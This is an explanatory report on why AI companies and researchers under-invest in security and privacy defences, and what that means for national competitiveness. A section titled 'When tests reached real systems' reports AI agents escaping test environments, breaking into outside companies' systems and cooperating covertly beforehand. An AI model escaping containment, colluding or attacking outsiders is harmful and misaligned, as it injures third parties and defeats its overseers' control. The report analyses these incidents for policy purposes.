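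Almost all the harm from a jailbreak falls on outsiders, so the theory of spillovers predicts that companies will do little about it, but two of the four companies did a lot. They may have feared lawsuits, regulators or losing business customers, or their staff may have cared more.

AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) covers a broader ranking, the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly safety index. Anthropic came first, but the industry as a whole did badly on threats to humanity's survival. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven independent experts graded nine companies and that Anthropic led in five of the six areas. The grades cover matters such as transparency and governance, so a company could do well on them and still have weak security.

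Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched another index in December. The index tests whether models' refusals hold up against common tricks. It also tests whether the models answer harmless questions, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless.

Public rankings like these may weaken one cause of underinvestment, because customers can now see a difference they couldn't see before. But the rankings test what a model will do for an unknown user, while the Gordon–Loeb calculation is mostly about protecting the company's network. A company could come first in every ranking and still have poor network security.

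### Why researchers publish more attacks than defences

*Defence research* is work on preventing, detecting or limiting attacks rather than demonstrating them. If researchers show that a few stickers on a road sign can make a car's software misread it, defence researchers might train the software to read the sign correctly anyway.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences among those cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 further surveys that allowed the same comparison, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1.

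The first result depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. If we count a paper once for every review that cites it, attack papers outnumber defence papers by 787 to 563. One review, on attacks that need no knowledge of a model's inner workings, cites 172 attack papers and only five defence papers. Without it, the count is 615 to 558. Without another review, on defences that come with a mathematical guarantee, it is 768 to 401.

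The definition of an attack also matters. Zhang includes tools that help people avoid face recognition because they defeat a system, but they are a defence for someone who doesn't want a shop's cameras to recognise her.

The differences between conferences are more striking than the totals.

| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers for each defence paper |
|---|---|
| All security conferences and journals | 2.10 |
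| Four leading security conferences | 1.95 to 3.50 |
| All AI conferences and journals | 1.12 |
| Four leading general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI) | 0.71 to 0.95 |
| Three leading computer vision conferences | 4.64 to 17.00 |

Companies publish many papers at the general AI conferences, where defence papers outnumber attack papers. We would expect the opposite if commercial priorities were pushing researchers away from defence. Zhang didn't record authors' affiliations, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

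Zhang's main explanation is that universities and conferences reward attacks more than defences. A researcher can publish an attack after breaking one system once, but to publish a defence she has to show that it survives many kinds of attack, including ones designed to get around it, without making the system slower or less accurate. A later paper may still break it. Researchers who study attacks can also choose conditions that suit them. Attacks on federated learning, for example, work best when each change a phone sends back comes from a single example.

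Protecting a neural network may also cost more than copying it. A university laboratory can copy one by measuring the physical signals a chip gives off, with equipment that is fairly easy to buy. Preventing this may require a new chip design. Few universities could produce one, and none could put it into millions of devices.

The other explanation is that companies may keep their defences secret, as they probably do with some of their robustness research, while outsiders who find a hole in a chatbot publish it. One of the reviews, on the theft of models from phones and other devices, reported no known defence from industry for several kinds of theft. That could mean there were none, or that nobody had described them in public.

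AI companies may have done some of the missing defence research without publishing it, and academic rewards would cause some of the shortage even if no company were involved. But unpublished defences help only the firms that have them. A small developer or a hospital that runs its own model has to rely on published ones.

Zhang accepts the objection that research on newer topics should concentrate on attacks, because nobody can defend against dangers they don't understand. But the gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021, when researchers had already spent years on some kinds of attack. It seems to narrow after 2022, though this is probably because reviews take years to catch up with new papers.

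Another objection is that there are already enough papers on defences and too few people putting them into practice. The FAR.AI test supports this, at least for jailbreaks. Some companies already had good defences running while others sold models that could be jailbroken for under $300, and more research papers might not have changed that.

### Leading firms and everyone else's software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a free program that many other programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw.

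Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone can read and use for free. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, from fields such as power, water and health care.

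Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If that is roughly right, the $104 million would pay for itself by preventing about 0.02% of one year's losses. That sum is also about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The true cost was probably lower, since the credits are valued at Anthropic's own prices. But Anthropic also gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model to everyone in April.

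Anthropic's support looks less generous for fixing flaws than for finding them. The company wrote in June that the hard part was now to check, report and patch the flaws. If each of 10,000 flaws took a programmer one day, the work would take 40 years and, at $150,000 a year, cost $6 million, more than the company had donated. Many of the flaws were in the partners' own products, and large companies can pay their own engineers. Volunteers who maintain free programs in their spare time have a harder job, although the model can also write patches for them.

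The project also helped Anthropic's business. Partners pay for the model once their credits run out, and Anthropic now sells a product that scans software for flaws. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so it is helping to protect against a threat that its own work makes more likely. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them.

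Still, this is close to the shared security fix that five equal firms might each wait for another to pay for. Anthropic paid for it without having most of the market. It could hold the model back partly because it was ahead, which fits the theory that companies behave better when no competitor is close behind. Anthropic alone also decided who got the strongest defensive tool and in what order. In October 2026 it opened access to more security professionals, in three tiers, but applicants still need its approval.

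#### Proofs for 123 libraries

Programmers can test software by feeding it millions of random inputs and watching for crashes, a method called *fuzzing*. Fuzzing can't cover every input, because even a 100-byte file can take more forms than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Formal verification* instead uses a mathematical proof about every possible input, and a small program checks each step of the proof.

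Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026 the company and its partner Theorem published proofs for 123 *libraries*, free code that other programs build on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that Claude wrote the proofs and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody could read that much, so the automatic checker is essential.

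The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified description of one type of chip and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the software will finish normally without a crash or memory error, but it could still give a wrong answer. For example, a library that checks digital signatures could pass and still accept a forged one.

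The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a free testing service that Google runs for open-source software, so two rival companies contributed to the result. Neither can charge the thousands of firms that use the libraries. Under Arrow's theory, we would expect very little of this work. Size may be one reason it happened anyway, and advertising may be another, because a company that sells AI to programmers gains a lot by showing that its AI can do in weeks or months what used to take years.

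### When tests reached real systems

The same companies had trouble containing their own models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments that were supposed to be secure and broke into other companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases of their own. Anthropic blamed its first cases partly on a configuration mistake that had left the test machines connected to the internet, and partly on the models, which had ignored signs that the systems they were attacking were real.

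These incidents are relevant to how much companies spend on *isolation*, the barriers that keep a model under test away from everything else. Dominance is the weakest explanation for the incidents, because all four companies have strong rivals. The victims were also outsiders, so customers' ability to switch easily would not have protected them.

Until 2026, careless test setups rarely mattered, because few models could have done much damage even with an internet connection. But cutting a test machine off from the internet is one of the oldest precautions in computing. Anthropic had also announced in April that its new model could outdo nearly all human hackers, so Anthropic, at least, knew of the danger by July.

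Racing against rivals could explain why companies that knew about the danger didn't double-check. Suppose another week of checks would cost a laboratory $1 million in staff time and cut the chance of an escape from 20% to 10%. If an escape would cost the laboratory $100 million, the checks save it an expected $10 million and are worth doing. But if the delay would also lose it $15 million in sales to a rival, the checks cost $16 million and the laboratory skips them. If an escape would cost other people a further $400 million, skipping the checks saves the laboratory $16 million but costs society, including the laboratory, an expected $50 million.

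The numbers are invented, and no company has said that it skipped checks to save time. In these incidents, the models' new abilities probably exposed a weakness that had been there for years. Companies probably had little reason to find it earlier because they were racing each other and other people would bear the damage. If racing matters most, incidents should cluster around competing launches, and a company with a clear lead should have fewer. If the novelty of the abilities matters most, incidents should become rare as companies learn.

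The available spending figures don't show how much a laboratory spends to protect its models or isolate its tests. Egan and colleagues cite an expectation that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would together spend up to $320 billion on AI in 2025, mostly to build and run it. Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July, but that work covers much besides security. The $104 million for Glasswing goes toward protecting other people's software.

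The Gordon–Loeb limit gives a rough idea of what such a figure would mean. A laboratory that spent $1 billion a year on its own security and stayed within the limit must expect to lose at least $2.7 billion a year without that protection, for example through a 10% chance of losing $27 billion. Spending $50 million would be justified only if the expected loss were at least $136 million, which seems small for companies with tens of billions in revenue. So a small security budget would suggest that a company thinks a breach unlikely, expects others to bear most of the damage, or has found that more spending wouldn't help much. An outsider would need to know the probability of a breach to tell which, and the companies may not know it themselves.

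## How could skewed research affect a country's competitiveness?

When a company's weak security lets criminals into other people's systems, many of the victims live in the company's own country, and its government has to deal with the damage. Governments also worry about falling behind other countries. *National competitiveness* is a country's ability to develop, use and sell a technology at least as well as its rivals. A country can do well at one of these three and badly at another. For example, its companies might invent the best chatbots while most foreign programmers build on another country's.

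The best-known official warning about this comes from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. In 2021 it said that consolidation in the AI industry threatened American competitiveness in five ways.

### The commission's five warnings

The warnings appear in *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report. The table's last column is a judgement based on evidence in earlier sections.

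| Warning | NSCAI's argument | Would many small firms cause it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Brain drain | Companies hire away the professors who do basic research and teach the next generation. | Yes, since more employers would still compete for them |
| Diversity | Only rich institutions can afford leading research, so the field draws on fewer kinds of people. | Partly, because the costs would still be high |
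| Research focus | Companies neglect work that has no commercial return. | Yes |
| Competition | High costs and takeovers leave start-ups with few ways to grow. | No |
| Regional divergence | A few cities get most of the jobs and the gains. | Probably, since small firms cluster too |

Only the warning about competition depends on there being few firms. The other warnings would mostly hold in any expensive, for-profit AI industry.

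The government also contributed to the brain drain. According to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), the National Science Foundation funded $165 million of core AI research in 2018 but had no money for another $185 million of proposals that reviewers had rated well. A professor whose good proposal fails for lack of funds has a reason to leave, regardless of what companies offer.

Regional divergence could even help a country compete. Five coastal cities accounted for more than 90% of the growth in American "innovation sector" jobs between 2005 and 2017. The commissioners regretted that this left talent unused elsewhere, but accepted that clusters like Silicon Valley speed up innovation because knowledge spreads faster and competition is stronger.

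On competition, the commissioners cited a press article saying that large technology companies bought 90% of Silicon Valley's AI start-ups between 2013 and 2018. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have grown from small companies into two of the three strongest model makers. Their growth is only a partial counterexample, since both relied on computing power from much larger firms.

### What shareholders won't pay for

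The commissioners reasoned that American technology firms answer to their shareholders, who gain only from what the firms can sell. The firms will therefore "logically not invest" in security needs or uncertain basic research that brings them no commercial benefit. China's government, by contrast, can direct money to whatever it considers important.

Firms are even less likely to fund research when the returns are decades away. Suppose a research programme costs 100 today and will be worth 300 in 20 years. Investors who want a return of 15% a year value that 300 at only 18 today, so the firm turns the programme down, even if it would collect the whole 300. A government that can borrow at 3% values it at 166 and should fund the programme. Susan Gordon, a former senior US intelligence official, drew the same contrast between governments with long horizons and companies that do what is commercially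 expedient, according to the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025).

NSCAI's main example was machine learning. Around 2000 it seemed to have little commercial promise, and federal grants kept it going until there was enough computing power and data. The National Science Foundation, for instance, supported Andrew Barto's work on reinforcement learning through the lean 1990s, and companies now use that method to train language models. NSCAI also cited a study that found universities and federally funded non-profits had produced 82% of the algorithms in use, and private companies 18%. The study covers business computing in general, and many of those algorithms must date from before companies did much AI research.

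People with quite different politics agree that private investment can neglect industries the country needs. A bipartisan task force of the Council on Foreign Relations named shortfalls of private capital in strategically important areas as one of the two market failures that matter most for American security, according to Axios' *Government needs to intervene to support tech sector, bipartisan group says* (2025). ITIF usually defends large firms, but in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 3* (2026) it also describes serious flaws in how American capitalism invests, because companies' own decisions determine whether the country keeps the industries it needs. However, ITIF's president, Atkinson, thinks basic research already gets too much attention, and in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* (2026) he calls for more engineering and more involvement from industry.

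Firms do make some uncertain bets. Investors kept funding OpenAI when analysts expected it to lose about $5 billion in 2024. They will accept a high risk of failure if the potential payoff is huge and the company can keep it. They avoid work whose payoff is small or goes mostly to other people.

NSCAI's commissioners listed research areas that deserved public money and expected some of them to attract little private investment. What has happened since is a rough test of that expectation. Companies have done a lot of work on testing, robustness and privacy methods such as federated learning, all of which were on the list. But the commissioners did identify a real gap in at least one area, the behaviour of many AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues later found no papers on the dangers of this from the three leading laboratories, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents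 cooperated covertly before attacking other companies.

Because profit drives this effect, breaking up large firms would not cure it and might make it worse. Corrigan thinks AT&T's telephone monopoly partly explains why its Bell Labs could do basic science with no immediate use. Work done there won nine Nobel prizes. Papers for a U.S. House hearing describe the laboratory's final decline in the 2000s and its closure by 2008. They also report that businesses paid for only about 5% of the basic research done in universities.

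### Who wrote the warning?

Several of the commissioners ran parts of the industry they were assessing. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* names Oracle chief executive Safra Catz, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business. Moore and Horvitz abstained from two chapters, including the one on consolidation, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

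Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, saw the commission as part of the problem. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) compares technology companies' hold on AI research to the US military's influence on science during the Cold War, when dissenting researchers suffered for their views. She describes the commission as "populated by tech executives", according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, and criticises its call to "democratise" access to AI research.

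Her objection is strongest against the remedy. The commissioners wanted the government to subsidise researchers' computing through a group of cloud platforms. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell cloud computing, so public money would have gone to companies whose executives sat on the commission. Researchers would also have become more used to those companies' services. The diagnosis is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because the chapter includes the complaint that commercial agendas are "dictating the future of AI".

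Whittaker also argues that the AI advances of the 2010s came from concentrated data and computing power rather than scientific breakthroughs. This understates the importance of the transformer, which was a new idea as well as a product of Google's resources.

### When every company makes the same bet

Corrigan warns that American AI could become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same weaknesses and blind spots. For years, he writes, a small group of rich companies all tried to build ever-larger language models. A country in this position could miss a better approach, and one flaw could affect everyone at once.

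Corrigan traces the sameness partly to deals between start-ups and cloud companies. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and computing credits in OpenAI, in a deal that made Microsoft its exclusive cloud supplier. Credits can be spent only on computing, so they give a company little reason to use less of it. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on ‘Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition’* (2025), he argues that without such deals, high costs would have pushed developers to look for cheaper methods.

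#### DeepSeek

Corrigan's main example of a missed approach comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models rivalled American ones at a lower price and could be downloaded by anyone. American restrictions had limited its access to advanced chips, so it had to find a more efficient way to train its models. Corrigan thinks a more varied American industry might have found this method first. He compares the episode to the 1970s, when small, fuel-efficient Japanese cars set back General Motors, Ford and Chrysler for decades.

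DeepSeek's success is good evidence that the leading American AI companies had neglected efficiency, but weaker evidence that concentration was to blame. Corrigan himself says DeepSeek economised because chips were scarce, and an American industry of twenty well-funded companies could have neglected efficiency too. The setback was also much milder than the carmakers'. DeepSeek published its models, so American engineers could study them straight away, and American companies still make the strongest ones. A rival that kept its discovery secret would better show how much harm a technological surprise can do.

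#### CrowdStrike

Corrigan cites CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on computers in many industries, as an example of shared failure. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports, hospitals and government agencies. Suppose 100 hospitals each depend on an AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing in a given year.

| Suppliers | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Hospitals hit by each failure | Average number of hospitals hit per year |
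|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 1 |

The average is the same in every row, but if all 100 hospitals' systems fail together, patients can't go to another hospital as they could if only one failed. A single supplier might still be more reliable than small ones. If its chance of failure were 0.2% a year, the average would fall to 0.2 hospitals a year, but a rare failure would close all 100 at once.

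Having five suppliers protects the hospitals only if their systems fail for different reasons. If all five rented computers from the same cloud company, one fault there could stop them all. But models that look alike may not share every weakness. In FAR.AI's tests, some leading models' safeguards held up far better than others'. Corrigan's point about common blind spots therefore applies more to the choice of research direction than to security.

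### The case for large national firms

The opposing argument is that the United States needs its largest companies to stay ahead of China, so the government shouldn't regulate them heavily or break them up. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) describes and rejects this view, and notes that its supporters make an exception for public funding of research that companies can later turn into products.

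Corrigan thinks the argument has some merit. Large firms control the data, computing power and money that modern AI needs, and American leadership would almost certainly suffer if they declined. ITIF adds that these firms attract talent, pay for infrastructure that the government would otherwise lack, and give the United States leverage over countries that depend on it.

Events since 2021 suggest that the large firms can match China's resources, which the commissioners had doubted. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, while Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That gap is partly due to American restrictions on chip sales, not only to private spending.

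However, firms can be large without government protection from competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built the American lead while competing fiercely with each other, so that lead is weak evidence of how they would behave if they were protected. Glickman, Kak and Myers West argue from earlier waves of technology that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country competitive. Corrigan adds that even a forced break-up would leave most of a company's engineers and computers in the country.

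The American defence industry is the usual cautionary example. The Defense Science Board's *21st Century Industrial Base for National Defense* (2026) describes how the major contractors merged after the Cold War. The mergers followed "the Last Supper", a 1993 dinner at which Pentagon leaders told defence executives to expect consolidation. According to Corrigan, defence officials believe the mergers left them too reliant on a few suppliers that have fallen behind commercial firms in many technologies. The comparison is imperfect because a defence contractor sells mainly to one customer, while an AI company that stopped improving would quickly lose business to its rivals.

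### Who leads, and whose models do people use?

The strongest public models are still American, so five years of further consolidation have not visibly harmed the United States' ability to develop the best technology. Competitiveness also depends on selling that technology, and the country looks weaker on that measure, at least on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models and switch easily between them.

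| Period | Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.2% |
| 2025, average | 13% |
| 2025, peak | nearly 30% |
| 7–13 September 2026 | 48% |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | 53% |

The first three figures, which cover only open-weight models, come from ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025). The last two are calculated from weekly totals in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In September, developers used Chinese models nearly three times as much as American ones, although Yicai described the Chinese models as less capable.

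#### What one platform can show

*State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens, all of which passed through OpenRouter. It doesn't include companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so "global usage" is the wrong name for these numbers.

Spending on the platform is also small. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts its traffic at 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, up from 5.4 trillion in a week a year earlier. By then, the average price of a paid token had fallen to $0.14 per million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体占79%词元用量，中国厂商占开源模型用量83%* (2026). If customers paid that price for every token, they would spend $35 million a week, or about $1.8 billion a year. That is less than 2% of the combined annual revenue rate of $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by August.

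Token counts also exaggerate the importance of AI agents, which repeatedly send the same files and instructions to a model. In October, the average request from an agent contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but 54% of spending.

Spending is therefore a better guide, and it has shifted too. In the week of 9 November, the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek received 34% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on models for programming, up from about 4% in early December 2025. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report relayed in 凤凰网's *美媒：开发者转向中国开放模型，OpenAI和Anthropic面临分流压力* (2026). Programming is a large part of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so this is the strongest sign that they could lose important customers.

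#### Did American companies give this market away?

Open-weight models handled about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 and passed 50% in February 2026. By then most of the best American models were closed, meaning customers could use them only through services their makers controlled. Seven of the ten developers with the most used open-weight models are Chinese, and those seven account for 83% of open-weight tokens.

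A company with the best model has good reason to keep it closed. If OpenAI published its strongest model, any cloud company could run it, and competition would push the price down toward the cost of the computing. The United States might benefit if the world's programmers built their products on American models, but that benefit wouldn't go to OpenAI's shareholders. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) warns against leaving the open-weight market to China for similar reasons.

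Closed models can't be the whole explanation, though. Most developers on OpenRouter run models on someone else's servers without downloading them, so openness matters to them mainly because it makes models cheap. OpenAI and Anthropic have launched cheaper, simpler products, but the Journal says customers are still leaving. Either those products are still too expensive for the work, or customers also want the freedom to change supplier or run the model themselves. The figures don't show which, because the popular Chinese models are both cheap and open. An American model that is both would be a better test, and Amazon's new open model, Ergo, has already attracted some use.

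It is also unclear how much the United States loses when an American start-up uses a Chinese model. Widder, Whittaker and West's *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) argues that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI. A start-up that runs DeepSeek's model on Amazon's servers, using Nvidia-designed chips, still pays two American companies. DeepSeek also can't switch off a downloaded copy, whereas OpenAI can cut off a customer at any time. The start-up would be more exposed if it came to rely on later versions and DeepSeek stopped publishing them.

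### When the state and its supplier disagree

The commissioners expected companies to neglect unprofitable security needs. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a willing customer, was over how the military could use Claude. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger defence systems.

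The courts have disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes the company's request for a rehearing. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was itself a security risk. That reasoning could apply to any company that keeps control of its model after selling access to it.

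Profit doesn't easily explain why a company would risk losing a large customer, though Anthropic may have been thinking of its staff or its reputation with other buyers. Corrigan gives examples with a clearer commercial motive. Some prominent AI firms have stayed deeply involved in China as relations worsened, and some have opposed American policies meant to hold back Chinese AI.

Competition probably strengthened the Pentagon's position, because it could turn to OpenAI, Google or xAI. If only one company made an adequate model, excluding it would hurt the military as much as the company. CNAS worries that such a supplier could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's ability to protect security interests. But it also points out that having many suppliers makes it harder to control who gets powerful AI and to agree on safety practices.

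It is also not obvious that the government's position served the country better. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lower safety standards for military AI would harm American security, since weapons and critical infrastructure have to work reliably. On that view, a supplier that insists on limits may be useful to the state even when officials find it annoying. The paper's argument draws on other safety-critical systems, not on a count of AI failures.

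### From weak privacy and security to lost ground

People who link neglected privacy and security research to national decline usually assume several steps in between. Evidence supports some of these steps, while others are only plausible.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sell or test AI with serious security gaps | Shown | Cheap ways past two leading models' safeguards, and the break-ins of summer 2026 |
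| These gaps make the public distrust AI | Assumed | Many Americans distrust AI, but they have other reasons too |
| Distrust reduces use of AI | Assumed | Sales have grown quickly despite it |
| Foreign customers leave American suppliers because of privacy or security | Assumed | Customers are moving, but price could explain it |
| Rivals obtain American companies' secrets | Assumed | Experts want protection, but the amount lost is unknown |
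| Lost secrets cost the country its lead | Assumed | American models are still ahead |
| A fault in widely used software disrupts a country | Shown for ordinary software | CrowdStrike in 2024, which was not an AI failure |

A March 2026 poll cited by CNAS found that 57% of American voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In another, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so their unease may have little to do with privacy. CNAS also observes that Americans have disliked social media companies for years without much change in regulation. The combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August 2026, which suggests that distrust isn't yet limiting sales overall. Hospitals and banks might still hold back for security reasons, since CNAS expects businesses and governments to be more cautious than consumers.

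Privacy could give open-weight models an advantage in export markets. A German hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers sends no patient records to China or the United States. If it uses an American chatbot, it has to trust the company's promises about privacy. No study here has measured how many customers choose a model for privacy reasons, and the price difference alone would persuade many of them.

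An AI company's secrets can leak through ordinary sales as well as theft. In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. IFP, a think tank that wants the United States to extend its lead in AI, recommends that several government agencies help companies counter hostile distillation. Better network security would make it harder to steal a model's parameters, but it wouldn't stop distillation, which requires only an account. To prevent distillation, a company would have to watch customers' questions more closely, which would leave them with less privacy.

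## Can public money or competition policy change what gets studied?

Public funding should produce more work on a topic if companies neglect it because they can't collect the benefits. Weakening a dominant firm should help if companies neglect the topic because that firm blocks everyone else. Trying either remedy tests the explanation behind it, as long as someone checks what researchers studied afterwards, but most available figures count dollars and projects instead.

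| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What should happen if that cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for neglected topics | Firms can't collect the benefits | A larger share of research goes to those topics |
| Public computing | Academics can't afford some questions | Academics take up questions they had dropped |
| Opening a dominant firm's technology | The firm stops others from building on its work | Outsiders, especially small firms, do more research |
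| Letting rivals cooperate | Racing | Companies test for longer and share the cost of fixes |
| Access to company data | Secrecy | More outsiders study harm in everyday use |

### Grants for topics that don't pay

In 2021 NSCAI urged Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, close to what the government spends on biomedical research. It also proposed a new National Technology Foundation, with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year, to help turn discoveries into working technology.

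Congress fell far short of the commission's schedule. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a publication of the Washington think tank CSIS, puts federal AI spending at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, when the schedule called for $16 billion. Spending had grown by about 27% a year since 2020, while the commission had asked for it to double every year. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, so the government was spending about three cents for each private dollar. It is unknown whether $32 billion would have changed the research agenda.

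The commission listed eleven research areas that private money might neglect, including privacy and machine learning that withstands attacks. It also listed AI systems that act on their own and "more general AI", which the leading companies now compete to build. A government that still followed the 2021 list would spend part of its money on work that OpenAI and Google would do anyway. The commissioners did expect the new foundation to update its priorities regularly.

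CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) recommends public money for research that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish. Funding research that companies wouldn't publish matters for security. A public grant that repeated a company's secret work on defences would look wasteful to the company, but everyone else could use the result.

Ordinary grants may not reach neglected topics. Public and non-profit bodies supported about half of the papers at leading AI conferences, but those papers included almost nothing on addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills. Only 6% of generative AI papers from six leading American universities dealt with harm in everyday use. If general grants were divided in the same proportion, a government would have to spend $333 million to get $20 million of research on such harm. It could instead reserve $20 million for that topic, though some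 applicants would relabel projects they already had in mind.

Part of the problem is that reviewers tend to favour familiar work. NSCAI proposed an award for individual researchers that would rank candidates by their highest score from any reviewer. Suppose three reviewers each give a conventional proposal 7 out of 10, and give an unusual one 10, 4 and 4. The conventional proposal has the higher average, 7 to 6, but the unusual one would win under NSCAI's rule because its highest score is 10. This would help topics that only one expert believes in, but it would also help proposals whose only supporter is mistaken or a friend of the applicant.

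The award was also meant to keep researchers in universities. It would have been worth about $5.5 million over five years, or $1.1 million a year, to cover a researcher's salary, staff and equipment. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in companies earn $1.94 million a year in income alone. The award could not have matched that, but it might have kept people who wanted to stay and lacked the money to do their research.

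### What universities contributed in the past

The commission's figure that 82% of algorithms came from universities and other non-profits is from *Building the algorithm commons* (Thompson, Ge and Sherry, 2020). The researchers went through more than 1,000 papers and 50 textbooks and listed about 300 algorithms that either solved a problem first or improved on the best existing method. According to Eastwood, they could trace the authors and institutions of 180 of the algorithms.

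The missing 120 algorithms could affect the result. If the 82% refers to the other 180, universities and non-profits produced about 148 of them. Even if companies produced all of the missing 120, the university and non-profit share of the full list would be about 49%. That assumption is extreme, so the main finding looks fairly safe.

The study's implications for AI are less clear. The algorithms span 70 years and include methods for sorting lists and planning a salesman's route. Textbooks can't include an algorithm that a company kept secret. The study shows that publicly supported researchers produced most of the shared foundations of computing, but not what companies would have invented if universities had done less.

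Thompson argues for public funding on the grounds that if one university researcher finds a better algorithm and publishes it, a hundred companies can use it without each paying to find it separately. This argument doesn't depend on the 82% figure. CSIS similarly argues that public research gives companies more to build on, so it increases private research instead of replacing it. CSIS names interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as areas that need public money. The case for interpretability is weaker, since it was the second-largest category of safety research at the three leading laboratories.

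### How much money reaches researchers

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main source of public money for American academic computer science. The Senate's draft budget for fiscal 2027 would increase its funding modestly, while the House backs a 20% cut, McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. Congress has until 11 December 2026 to agree on funding. The Senate would give the NSF $8.8 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That would fund a year of research in every field the NSF supports, and it is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in three months.

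Even the research money Congress approves doesn't always arrive. The NSF held back $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). A professor deciding whether to leave for a company has to consider whether her next grant will come through, as well as its size.

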